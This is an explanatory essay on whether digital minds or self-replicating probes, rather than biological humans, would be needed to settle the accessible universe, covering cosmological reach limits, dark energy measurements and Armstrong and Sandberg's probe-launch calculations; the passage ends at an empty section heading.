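# Digital successors and the settlement of the accessible universe

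## The accessible universe and the idea of digital successors

A digital successor is a mind that runs on artificial hardware and takes over roles that biological humans now hold. Many writers on the far future expect such minds, rather than people in spacecraft, to carry civilisation from Earth to other galaxies, mostly because of the distances. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so light takes roughly eight times as long to get there as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Whether intelligence from Earth could cross such distances only by becoming digital depends on physics, engineering, economics and what people are willing to count as "us".

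Digital successors come in two main kinds. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A designed AI is not modeled on any particular brain and need not resemble a human mind. On some views of personal identity, an emulation that arrives in another galaxy is a person who has gone there. Few people would say that of a designed AI, though it might still carry human languages, knowledge and aims. "Posthuman" is a broader term for any descendant of humans, biological or digital, whose capacities far exceed ours. A heavily engineered organism that could sleep through a million-year voyage, for example, would be posthuman but not digital.

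### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that settling the universe requires digital successors can mean several things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as if it supported another.

The claim that digital successors, rather than living people, would settle the accessible universe has three versions. The strictest is that living people cannot make the trip at all, whether frozen, as embryos, or as generations born aboard the ship. One workable method would refute this. A milder version is that people could travel between galaxies, but would reach far fewer places because their ships would be slower or heavier than a probe carrying only machines. The third is that people could go as far as anyone, but digital settlers would still arrive before them or outgrow them afterwards. The first version depends on biology and engineering, the second on cosmology and rocketry, and the third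 on economics and politics. The answers can also vary with distance, since people might be able to reach Andromeda but nothing beyond it.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) notes that a craft would have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies and then still be able to slow down and found an outpost. He concludes that it would be "particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans to make such journeys". He does not say it would be impossible, and his conclusion concerns only the journey.

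Settlement also involves three roles that different beings could fill. The carrier crosses space, the builder constructs the settlement, and the inhabitant lives there afterwards. A machine could be carrier and builder and then raise human children from stored cells, so the inhabitants would be biological. If those people governed themselves, the machine would hardly be a successor. Even a proof that machines must make the journey would therefore not show that they must replace humanity once they arrive.

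### From Bernal to Bostrom

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal set out an early version of the idea in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined hollow globes in space, each housing tens of thousands of people, and expected some of the globes to leave eventually for other stars. He also expected surgeons to move living brains into mechanical housings and link them into compound minds. Bernal's travellers still had organic brains, but he added the idea that the beings who settle space might give up the human body, and that humanity might split, with the older kind keeping the Earth.

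In "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" (1980), the American physicist Frank Tipler applied the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines to uncrewed space probes. A probe would travel to a star, build copies of itself from local material and send them onwards. Tipler estimated that such probes could cover the galaxy in under 300 million years, and argued that if intelligent aliens existed, their probes should already be here. He also pointed out that a probe with the right genetic information could synthesise an egg cell and grow members of its makers' species on arrival. The idea of a machine that delivers biological settlers is therefore nearly as old as that of the self-replicating probe.

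Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, contributed the idea of digital minds in *Mind Children* (1988). In his best-known scenario, a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the person is running on a computer. Moravec held that a person is a pattern that can move between materials. He also saw designed robots as humanity's offspring and expected them to outcompete humans, so he is also a source for the competition reading.

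In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster loses about 10^14 potential human lives if the settlers are biological, and about 10^29 if computers run their minds. He used these estimates to turn speculation about technology into an ethical argument. The second estimate is 10^15 times the first, which is one reason the later literature pays so much attention to digital inhabitants.

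### How far anything from Earth can go

Bostrom's figures covered one supercluster. The accessible universe is much larger, but it has a limit because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), two teams announced in early 1998 that distant exploding stars seemed to be moving away rapidly under some unidentified repulsion. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy and attribute about 70% of the universe's energy to it. Gravity still holds together planets, galaxies and small groups of galaxies, including the Local Group (the Milky Way and 54 neighbours), but the gaps between such groups are growing.

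Distances between galaxies grow as space expands, so cosmologists use comoving distance, which is the actual distance divided by the scale factor, a. The scale factor measures how much space has stretched relative to today (a = 1 now, and a = 2 when every large gap has doubled). Galaxies stay nearly still in comoving terms, while a traveller covers less comoving distance each year as space expands. Light leaving Earth today crosses one comoving light year in its first year. Once space has doubled, the same light needs two years to cross each comoving light year.

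In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years, so light will cover half as much of the grid in each such period as in the one before. These distances add up to a finite total, which for perfectly exponential growth is 12 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. The real expansion is not yet exponential, because matter still makes it somewhat faster than its final rate. Ord's numerical calculation, which uses the measured mix of matter and dark energy, gives 16.5 billion light years.

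Ord calls a sphere of that radius around the Earth the affectable universe. It contains every place that something leaving now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. Cosmologists already called its edge the event horizon. Shortly after the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the final distance to the horizon is about 18 billion light years, close to the 17.3 billion from the simple calculation above. The accessible universe, the part that real spacecraft could reach, is smaller, and its size depends on how fast they fly and when they leave.

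Ord calculates from surveys of galaxy density that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. He rounds the number of galaxies to 20 billion because the counts are uncertain. This is under 5% of the galaxies in the region we can now see, and most of what appears in the deepest telescope images is permanently out of reach. The sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and the visible region has a radius of 46.4 billion, so the sphere has about 0.045 times the volume.

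Light sent from here can reach somewhat beyond 14.4 billion light years, the approximate distance at which galaxies begin to recede from us faster than light. The expansion of space carries the light along too, so it can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light when it sets out. The 14.4 billion light year distance is commonly mistaken for the limit of the accessible universe.

The distances and travel times on Ord's map also affect what kind of traveller could use it. A craft that goes beyond 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable region, can never come home or get a message back. Even at light speed, half of the reachable galaxies lie within 30 billion years of travel, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. Stars will still be burning at most of these destinations when the craft arrives. After roughly 150 billion years, the groups of galaxies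 will be too far apart for anything to cross between them, and whoever lives in each will be limited to what it contains. Departure is not urgent on a human scale, since each year of delay shrinks the reachable volume by only about one part in five billion.

### What slower travel costs

A craft with mass must travel slower than light, which reduces how far it can go. In a short time dt, light crosses a comoving distance of c·dt/a. A craft that holds a constant fraction f of light speed, measured against the galaxies it is passing, crosses f·c·dt/a. Because f is the same at every step, adding up the steps gives a final radius of f times 16.5 billion light years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so craft travelling at this speed can reach a fraction f³ of the affectable universe.

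| Constant speed | Radius (light years) | Share of the affectable volume | Galaxies, if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed (the limit) | 16.5 billion | 100% | 20 billion |
| 50% | 8.25 billion | 12.5% | 2.5 billion |
| 10% | 1.65 billion | 0.1% | 20 million |
| 2% | 330 million | 0.0008% | 160,000 |

The reach reading is forceful because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of travel speed. If a probe can travel at half the speed of light and a ship with living passengers at only a tenth, the probe's descendants could reach 125 times as many galaxies. But the slower ship could still reach 20 million galaxies, with roughly 10^18 to 10^20 stars, and it would be odd to say that people who settled them had failed to leave home.

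The bottom row of the table is less reliable than the others because converting volume into galaxies assumes an even spread, and galaxies are clumped. Ord cites a radius of about 300 million light years as the scale at which the clumping starts to average out, and a craft needs about 2% of light speed to get that far. Below this speed, the number of reachable galaxies depends on what happens to lie near the Milky Way. For example, the Virgo cluster has around 1,000 galaxies some 50 million light years away, and whether a slow craft can reach it matters more to the count than any general formula. At 0.2% of light speed, the rule still gives about 160 galaxies, but 0.2% is roughly the speed needed to escape the Milky Way from the Earth's position, so a civilisation limited to less than that might never leave its own galaxy.

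The rule also assumes that the craft maintains its speed, but a coasting craft slows down relative to the galaxies around it because the expansion of space reduces its momentum. Light also loses momentum, by shifting to longer wavelengths. If the craft is moving well below light speed, its speed halves by the time space has doubled in scale. Ord puts the resulting loss of range at up to 50%. Under the cube rule, a 50% loss would leave about an eighth of the volume.

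A traveller can avoid most of this by thrusting continuously or by breaking the voyage into hops, stopping in a galaxy to refuel and setting off again at full speed. Galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so the stops would be short compared with the coasting, and the average speed would stay near the top speed. Hopping requires a carrier that can build a new launch site at every stop. Braking at the destination is a serious engineering problem, and a traveller that coasts the whole way has less braking to do because expansion has already slowed it.

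### If dark energy is changing

All the distances given so far assume that dark energy's density stays constant as space expands. This corresponds to w = −1, where w is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Ord explains that if w lies between −1 and −1/3, expansion continues to accelerate and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If w settles above −1/3, expansion stops accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies is no longer limited. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually pull apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

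Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a four-metre telescope in Arizona, has given cosmologists reason to doubt the cosmological constant. DESI maps a preferred spacing between galaxies, now about 500 million light years, that sound waves in the early universe left behind. The apparent size of this spacing at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times. DESI's second data release, in 2025, used some 14 million galaxies and quasars. Analysts usually fit the results with the formula w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value of w and wₐ sets how fast w changes. A cosmological constant would give w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) lists the 2025 fit that combined DESI with the cosmic microwave background and supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey. That fit gave a w₀ of about −0.75 and a wₐ of about −0.86,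 which departs from the constant by 4.2 standard deviations.

Physicists normally require 5σ before they claim a discovery, and the reported significance has since fallen. DESI's own data differ from a cosmological constant by only 2.3σ, according to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. Adding the microwave background raises this to 3.1σ, and any further increase depends on supernovae, whose brightness is hard to calibrate across telescopes. Lahav and Shah report that the combined significance dropped to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ after two supernova teams revised their calibrations and models. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for w with three supernova samples and got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

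Researchers disagree about how strongly a result of this size supports changing dark energy. Lahav and Shah equate 3.2σ with odds of about 5 to 1 in its favour. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, a sceptical paper of 2026, cites a Bayesian comparison that slightly favours a cosmological constant. It also points out that each DESI release reruns the same test on data that include the previous release, so the successive results cannot count as separate confirmations.

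The newest work agrees with DESI but doesn't settle the matter. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) used a different survey, which measures how matter bends the light of background galaxies, and again found w₀ above −1 and wₐ below 0. It is only partly an independent check, because the analysis also included DESI's distances and the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah, who belong to the DESI and Dark Energy Survey collaborations, prefer the Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". That seems about right for a 3σ result that recalibration recently weakened by most of a σ. Analysis of DESI's full five-year map, with 47 million objects, is due in 2027, but Lahav and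 Shah doubt that it can reach 5σ without many more supernovae.

If the evolving fit is correct and continues to hold, the horizon disappears. With Lahav and Shah's rounded values, w rises past −1/3 when space is about one and a half times its present scale. In roughly 6 billion years, matter again outweighs dark energy, and the expansion rate resumes its decline towards zero. The universe still expands forever, and Lahav and Shah find that the data do not favour a model in which it recollapses. In a matter-dominated universe, the scale factor grows only as time to the power 2/3, so the comoving distance light covers grows as the cube root of time. Doubling that distance takes eight times as long, but the distance has no upper bound.

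Even without a horizon, a coasting craft would have a finite range, because its speed falls as space expands. Only a traveller that re-accelerated could go on indefinitely. Unlimited range would not guarantee unlimited resources, however. Ord expects that most matter may have decayed before very late arrivals could use it, and that an expanding civilisation would eventually run into others.

The extrapolation is also long. The formula for w summarises the past behaviour of dark energy, and no accepted theory requires w to follow the same line for the next 6 billion years. For now, 16.5 billion light years is the sensible working figure.

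The reach reading of "requires" depends heavily on dark energy being constant. If it is, a ship that flies at a fifth of a probe's speed can never reach 124 of every 125 galaxies that the probe could. Without a cosmic horizon, the ship could reach the same galaxies later, provided it could keep re-accelerating, there were still stars to live around, and nobody else had settled there.

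## How small self-replicating machines could reach other galaxies

It is hard to accelerate a spacecraft to half or four-fifths the speed of light, and the craft must also survive the voyage and stop at the end of it. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out one way to do this for every reachable galaxy at once. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise. If a single solar system has enough material and energy to send craft to every galaxy within reach, then civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have sent craft that would be here by now.

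The argument depends on a method that known physics allows and that engineers might eventually manage. It assumes that people will one day be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do. Since cells reproduce and brains think, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence are achievable under these assumptions. With full automation, the size of a job is no obstacle, because machines can build more machines to do it.

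### A payload of 30 grams

The plan relies on self-replicating probes like Tipler's. Only the part that does the copying, called the payload, has to reach the other galaxy in working order. Each extra gram of payload increases the fuel and energy needed for the whole trip, so keeping it small is important.

For an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg take a design that the American researcher Robert Freitas published in 1980. His fusion-powered replicator would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Their smallest example is a paper design for a molecular assembler of about 4 × 10^-18 kilograms, which nobody knows how to build. Natural replicators lie in between. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs 5 × 10^-16 kilograms, and a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. From these examples, Armstrong and Sandberg settle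 on a replicator of 30 grams, including the computer and the manipulator arms.

An acorn has an easier task than the payload would. It falls into a biosphere that supplies air, water and mild temperatures, and it makes wood and leaves. The payload would probably land on an airless asteroid and would have to make refineries, solar collectors and eventually launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that roots already extract minerals from many kinds of ground, that a centipede-like body could move around on an asteroid, and that a machine could use lasers and mass spectrometers, which no plant has. These are fair reasons to think a small replicator is possible, but they don't show that it would weigh 30 grams rather than 30 kilograms.

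Emulated passengers would add very little mass to a spacecraft, whereas living ones would add tonnes. A diamond that used two carbon isotopes as ones and zeros would store 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. If 100 terabytes can record the connections in a human brain, one gram could hold all the world's data, on a 2011 estimate, plus the brain connections of everyone in Britain. DNA stores about a fiftieth as much per gram, and researchers had written 5.27 megabits into it by 2012. A working emulation may need far more data than a list of connections, but even at a thousand times as much per person, a gram of diamond would hold about 60,000 people.

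### Stopping at the other end

The launcher stays at home, so the probe carries no fuel for speeding up. It does carry the fuel for stopping, and this sets its launch mass through the relativistic rocket equation. Rearranged to give the mass ratio, the equation is

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the payload left afterwards, v is the speed to lose and u is the exhaust speed. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh(v/c), is close to v/c at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light, c. The exhaust speed is given by u/c = √(2η − η²), where η is the fraction of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's values for η give exhaust speeds of about 4% of light speed for nuclear fission, 8.4% for fusion and 57% for antimatter.

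A fission probe needs a mass of about 31 tonnes to stop 30 grams of payload from half the speed of light, because artanh(0.5) is 0.549, dividing that by 0.0397 gives 13.8, and the exponential of 13.8 is about a million. Stopping from 80% of light speed would take 32 million tonnes. A fusion probe needs 13.6 tonnes to stop from 80%, but would need more than a billion tonnes at 99%. An antimatter probe needs only 3.2 kilograms at 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use fission at 50%, fusion at 80% and antimatter at 99%, and round the masses up to 35 tonnes, 15 tonnes and 5 kilograms.

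The mass ratio is exponential, so it is very sensitive to the engine's efficiency. They assume that the fission rocket burns its uranium at 90% of the theoretical maximum, and admit that this may be their least conservative assumption. At 50% efficiency, which they say existing reactor designs could exceed, the launch mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,500 tonnes.

Other simplifications overstate how hard it is to stop the probe. The design has no magnetic sail, which could brake the probe against the target galaxy's magnetic field. The calculations also leave out how cosmic expansion slows the probe. A fission probe that arrived after space had doubled in scale would be moving at about 28% of light speed instead of 50%, and could stop with a launch mass of about 40 kilograms. More than half of the galaxies on the fission list are far enough away for this to apply.

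### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose powering the launches with a Dyson swarm, a large set of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its light. Most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Mercury would supply the material. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would have a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. A reflecting film could be hundreds of times thinner.

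Each stage of construction powers the next, beginning with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Sunlight there delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre. At an efficiency of one third, the panels produce 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that is used to launch rock off the planet. Launching a kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so a tenth of the power can lift about 33 kilograms each second. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn the rock into collectors and put them in orbit, and assume that half of it is suitable. At this rate, each square kilometre of collector provides enough power to build about 670 more in five years. The full sphere has an area of 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres, so it takes just under six rounds of growth to complete. In their simulation, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years.

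The exact growth rate matters surprisingly little. If each five-year round multiplied the collectors by ten rather than 670, construction would still take less than a century. Whether the system can reproduce itself at all matters much more. The calculation accounts for energy and rock, but it assumes that mines, refineries and launching machinery multiply as fast as the mirrors, with nobody there to repair them.

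### Launching to every galaxy at once

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their targets, whereas earlier writers usually pictured settlement as a series of short hops, with each colony founding the next. Because the space between galaxies is nearly empty, reaching a galaxy a billion light years away takes longer than reaching a nearby one but needs little more energy. One origin can therefore launch directly to billions of destinations, a number called its fan-out. On arrival, each payload builds its own swarm and launches to the stars around it, so two or three generations of settlement could cover everything within reach. With so few generations, settlements would have fewer chances to evolve away from the original plan.

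The launchers could be coilguns, which pull a projectile along a row of electromagnets, or they could push the probe with lasers or particle beams. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy supplied to the launcher ends up in the probe.

| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies | Probes | Total energy (joules) | Time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light | 116 million | 231 million | 1.13 × 10^29 | 30 minutes |
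| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% of light | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 1.37 × 10^30 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% of light | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 5.27 × 10^29 | 2.3 hours |

The "six hours" in the title refers to the fusion case, the slowest of the three. The fusion probes' kinetic energy equals about one hour of the Sun's total output, but the launch takes six hours because the swarm captures only a third of the sunlight and the launcher wastes half of the energy it receives. The antimatter total includes the energy needed to make the fuel. It assumes that factories can turn half of the swarm's power into antimatter, an efficiency that no existing method comes near.

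The six-hour figure measures energy, not how long the launches would take. Launching all the fusion probes in six hours would mean firing 70,000 every second. Spreading the launches over a thousand years would reduce this to one every 20 seconds, and the delay would shrink the reachable volume by only about one part in five million. The length of the launcher is a harder problem. A coilgun that accelerated the fusion probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel some 60 million kilometres long, about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Lasers and particle beams would need no barrel, but they would have to stay on target over a similar distance.

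### Why the galaxy counts differ from Ord's

The cube rule in the previous section gave 2.5 billion galaxies for craft at half the speed of light, about 22 times the 116 million here. Most of the gap arises because the cube rule applies to craft that maintain their speed, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probe coasts all the way. The probe therefore gets about 4 billion light years from home instead of 8.25 billion, which reduces the volume within its reach by a factor of 8.5.

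The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from the density of galaxies each calculation assumes. Armstrong and Sandberg start from 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe. Ord's rounded total of 20 billion reachable galaxies implies more than twice as many galaxies in the same volume. Faint galaxies have fewer stars, so the two estimates probably differ less in stars than in galaxies. At 99% of light speed, coasting reduces a probe's reach less than at lower speeds because the probe stays close to light speed for longer. At that speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's count is 4.1 billion galaxies and Ord's is 19 billion.

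### Dust

At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that theirs can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade blast, and can repair lesser damage. At 99% of light speed, a grain of 1.46 × 10^-12 kilograms, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, carries that much energy. If such grains lie at random with density ρ, a probe of cross-section A will on average meet dAρ of them over a distance d. Its chance of meeting none is exp(−dAρ), so the number of probes to launch for each expected arrival is

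R = exp(dAρ)

They fold the probe down to one square centimetre while it coasts, and estimate ρ at 2.79 × 10^-28 grains per cubic centimetre. Their text gives d as at most 4.09 megaparsecs, but this seems to be a slip for gigaparsecs, since their table of ranges has 4.09 × 10^9 parsecs. A distance of 4.09 megaparsecs is about 13 million light years, only about five times as far as Andromeda. It would make dAρ 0.0035 and R 1.004, so a single probe would almost always arrive. With the distance in the table, 1.26 × 10^28 centimetres, dAρ is 3.52 and R is about 34. They give R as 30.7, a difference that rounding in the inputs could produce, and send 40 probes to each galaxy.

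They say 40 probes will "guarantee" an arrival, but with R at 34 there is a 30% chance that all 40 fail to reach the most distant targets. The odds should be better than this, because the formula applies today's dust density to the whole voyage, and dust thins out as space expands. Allowing for this brings R down to between 3 and 4. The dust density also comes from an observational upper limit, so R may be lower still. The slower probes hit grains with less energy and cover shorter distances, so R stays below 2 and the plan is to send two probes to each galaxy.

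R rises exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 2 × 10^15 for the farthest galaxies, which rules them out for an unshielded probe. Armstrong and Sandberg list dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of their design. They write that a tenfold increase in large grains would make it hard even to leave the Local Group, but by their own formula a probe would still travel about 380 million light years on average before a fatal hit, well beyond the Virgo cluster. Dust is much denser inside the Milky Way, and they suggest that the probes may have to start from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy.

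### A heavier payload

The rocket equation fixes the ratio of launch mass to payload, so a payload a thousand times heavier needs a thousand times the energy. Armstrong and Sandberg repeated the calculation with Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, which is nearly 17 million times as heavy as theirs. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the space engineer Alex Ellery (2025) assumes a 10-tonne self-replicating "seed" factory for the Moon, which falls between those two masses. The middle row of the table scales the launch times to 10 tonnes.

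| Payload | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 10 tonnes | 19 years | 230 years | 88 years |
| 500 tonnes | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

Even 11,400 years is short compared with a voyage of millions or billions of years. A civilisation that spent a thousandth of its swarm's output on the project would need 11 million years for the heaviest fusion fleet, and the delay would lose it about 0.2% of the reachable volume. Energy alone therefore does not rule out large ships. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, life support, a library and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but they do not recommend it because it would weigh thousands of tonnes.

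A larger craft is not necessarily at greater risk from dust, because it has a larger cross-section but can also carry shielding. "Eternity in Six Hours" simply assumes that the 500-tonne craft needs as many spares as the small probe. In the paper's dust model, the number of grains above a given mass falls as that mass to the power 5/6, while the area of a craft grows only as its mass to the power 2/3. If the largest grain a craft could survive rose in proportion to the craft's mass, the 500-tonne craft would meet only about a sixteenth as many dangerous grains as the small probe.

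### Whether there is enough fuel

Fuel is a tighter limit than energy. A fission probe with a 500-tonne payload would weigh about 580 million tonnes at launch, 95% of it uranium. The plan requires 231 million such probes, which together need about 1.3 × 10^20 kilograms of uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms, assuming uranium makes up one part in 100 million of the planet. This fleet would need about 40,000 times that amount. To extract it from rock with the same concentration of uranium, the builders would have to process over 2,000 times the mass of the Earth.

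The shortage is worse if the rockets can use only uranium-235, the isotope on which the rocket calculation is based. Ellery assumes that uranium-235 makes up 0.72% of uranium elsewhere, as it does on Earth. Even the 30-gram fission fleet would then use over a third of Mercury's uranium-235, and the heavy fleet would need about six million times what Mercury has. Reactors can breed fuel from the more common uranium-238, so the larger figure is not a firm limit.

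Uranium-235 also decays, by half every 700 million years. Almost nine in ten of the fission targets are more than 2 billion light years away. At half the speed of light, a probe would take at least 4 billion years to reach them and would arrive with no more than a few per cent of its uranium-235. The fusion design has a similar problem because it burns tritium, which decays by half in about 12 years. Other fuels could solve both problems. Thorium, which Ellery proposes as a reactor fuel for the Moon, has a half-life of 14 billion years. A probe could carry thorium and breed it into fissile uranium before braking. The fusion design could use deuterium and helium-3, which are both stable and release about as much energy as deuterium and tritium.

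Several changes would reduce the heavy fleet's shortage. Meteorites contain three to four times as much thorium as uranium, so using both would cut the shortfall from 40,000-fold to around 9,000-fold. Relying on cosmic expansion for part of the braking would cut the average fuel load by roughly another factor of a hundred. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which would reduce the number of probes by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. With all three changes, Mercury's supply might be enough. Even without these savings, Mercury's uranium would fuel about 5,000 of the 500-tonne probes if the rockets could burn uranium-238 as well, so a heavy fleet could also expand in steps.

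The heavy fusion fleet looks better supplied with fuel. If it burned deuterium and helium-3, it would need about 2 × 10^20 kilograms of helium-3, and Ellery estimates that the upper tenth of Jupiter's atmosphere has 7 × 10^20 kilograms. Collecting it would be difficult, because at the mining rate he cites, one tonne a year for each 100-tonne robotic balloon or aircraft, a trillion of these machines would take about 200,000 years.

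### Working after millions of years

A probe travelling at half the speed of light would reach Andromeda in about 5 million years. At 99% of light speed, the trip would take about 2.5 million years as measured from Earth and, because of time dilation, about 360,000 years on board. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a payload that can lie inert between stars can probably lie inert between galaxies, since only the waiting time differs. That inference is weak because some kinds of damage build up with time and distance. At 99% of light speed, each hydrogen nucleus the probe meets in the thin gas between galaxies would strike it with about 5.7 billion electronvolts, an energy comparable to that of particles in an accelerator. At the average density of ordinary matter in the universe, about one atom in every four cubic metres, more than 10^20 of these nuclei would hit each square centimetre over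 a billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that drag would barely slow the probe, but they do not estimate what this radiation would do to its memory and machinery.

A probe could keep many copies of its data and correct errors as they appeared, but then it would not be inert. It would need power, working computers and spare material far from any star for longer than any machine has ever run, all within a frontal area of one square centimetre. Ellery sets a target of 200 years of reliable operation for a probe travelling to a star 20 light years away at a tenth of light speed, and assumes repairs on board from a stock of parts. A probe travelling to Andromeda at half light speed would have to last 25,000 times as long. Ellery suggests that on the Moon it might be cheaper to let worn-out factories crumble and rebuild them from the debris than to maintain them for centuries, but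 a probe in flight has only the material it carries.

Copying introduces errors. Ellery would control them with error-correcting codes for the instructions, precise measurement of the parts, and a cap on the number of generations, modelled on the limit to how often human cells can divide. Direct launches keep the number of settlement generations low, but the machines at each stop must still copy themselves many times before they can build a swarm. Checking the stored instructions is fairly easy, but keeping the copies' tools accurate is harder, because a worn lathe or printer can pass its faults on to the next machine even if the instructions are perfect.

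### What engineers have built

Freitas (1981) described a self-replicating lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed, a design from a NASA summer study. A later project, covered in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, assembled simple self-replicating computers from separate logic gates and partly demonstrated how to sort lunar soil into useful materials. The project's engineers judged the complete system feasible if they could combine existing technologies in new ways, but they did not build it.

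Ellery's numbers for the Moon show the appeal of self-replicating factories. If each 10-tonne factory makes two copies of itself every six months, the number of factories triples each time and reaches about 1.6 million after 13 generations, or six and a half years. In slides for NASA, Ellery spreads the first factory's cost of $750,000 per kilogram over all its descendants and gets less than 50 cents per kilogram. Such growth would be more than fast enough for Mercury, reaching about 59,000-fold in five years, compared with 670-fold in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. However, no such factory exists, and both the 10-tonne mass and the six-month replication time are assumptions.

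The hardware is at a much earlier stage. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) presents RepRap, a 3D printer that can print some of its own plastic parts, as a step towards a machine that can build anything, including itself. Such a machine also needs motors, sensors and electronics. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), a preprint from Ellery's group, describes a direct-current motor with printed parts throughout. The rotor is plastic filled with iron particles, Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets, and a hobby cutting machine cut the coils from copper foil.

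The motor ran at up to 700 revolutions per minute, but the team judged it too weak for practical use. The foil allowed only 17 turns of wire per pole. The team had also tried printing conductive plastic tracks, but these overheated at low voltage. A version with printed magnets, a printed rotor and ordinary copper windings reached 54% of the speed of the commercial model they had copied, so the wiring was the main fault. The team used three printing methods and bought materials such as neodymium magnet powder, and people assembled the parts by hand. A replicator would have to make those materials from rock and assemble the parts itself.

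Electronics may be harder to make than motors. In *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, an earlier Space.com report, Ellery said that making solid-state chips on the Moon would be "virtually impossible" and that his group was considering vacuum tubes. The lunar project in Freitas and Merkle's survey had also chosen tubes and relays. Both choices follow from the need for closure, which *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) treats as a constraint on the whole design. A machine has closure if it can make all its own parts, along with the tools, materials, energy and instructions needed to make them. If it cannot make even one component, replication stops once the supply from home runs out. Simple parts and common minerals make closure easier, and Ellery designs his factory around them, though it still needs tungsten, nickel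 and cobalt from asteroids.

No theory yet establishes how small a replicator can be. Constructor theory describes the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) treats a theory of the universal constructor as not yet achieved, and argues that any such device must be macroscopic. That requirement doesn't rule out Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payload, which is macroscopic, but it does suggest that their molecular assembler could not serve as a universal constructor.

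The two designs conflict in a way that neither resolves. Ellery's machine can make all its own parts because they are simple and bulky, while Armstrong and Sandberg need to fit an artificial intelligence and a complete factory into 30 grams. A vacuum-tube computer able to run that intelligence would weigh far more than the rest of the probe. The payload could instead bring compact chips from home and use them to run a cruder factory, which would grow until it could make its own chips. Living cells replicate themselves and weigh far less than a gram, so a 30-gram machine may eventually be possible. On present evidence, the table's 10-tonne row is a better guide to what sending an early replicator would require. A machine of that weight would be hundreds or thousands of times lighter, rather than millions of times lighter, than a ship carrying people.

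## Whether humans could make the journey

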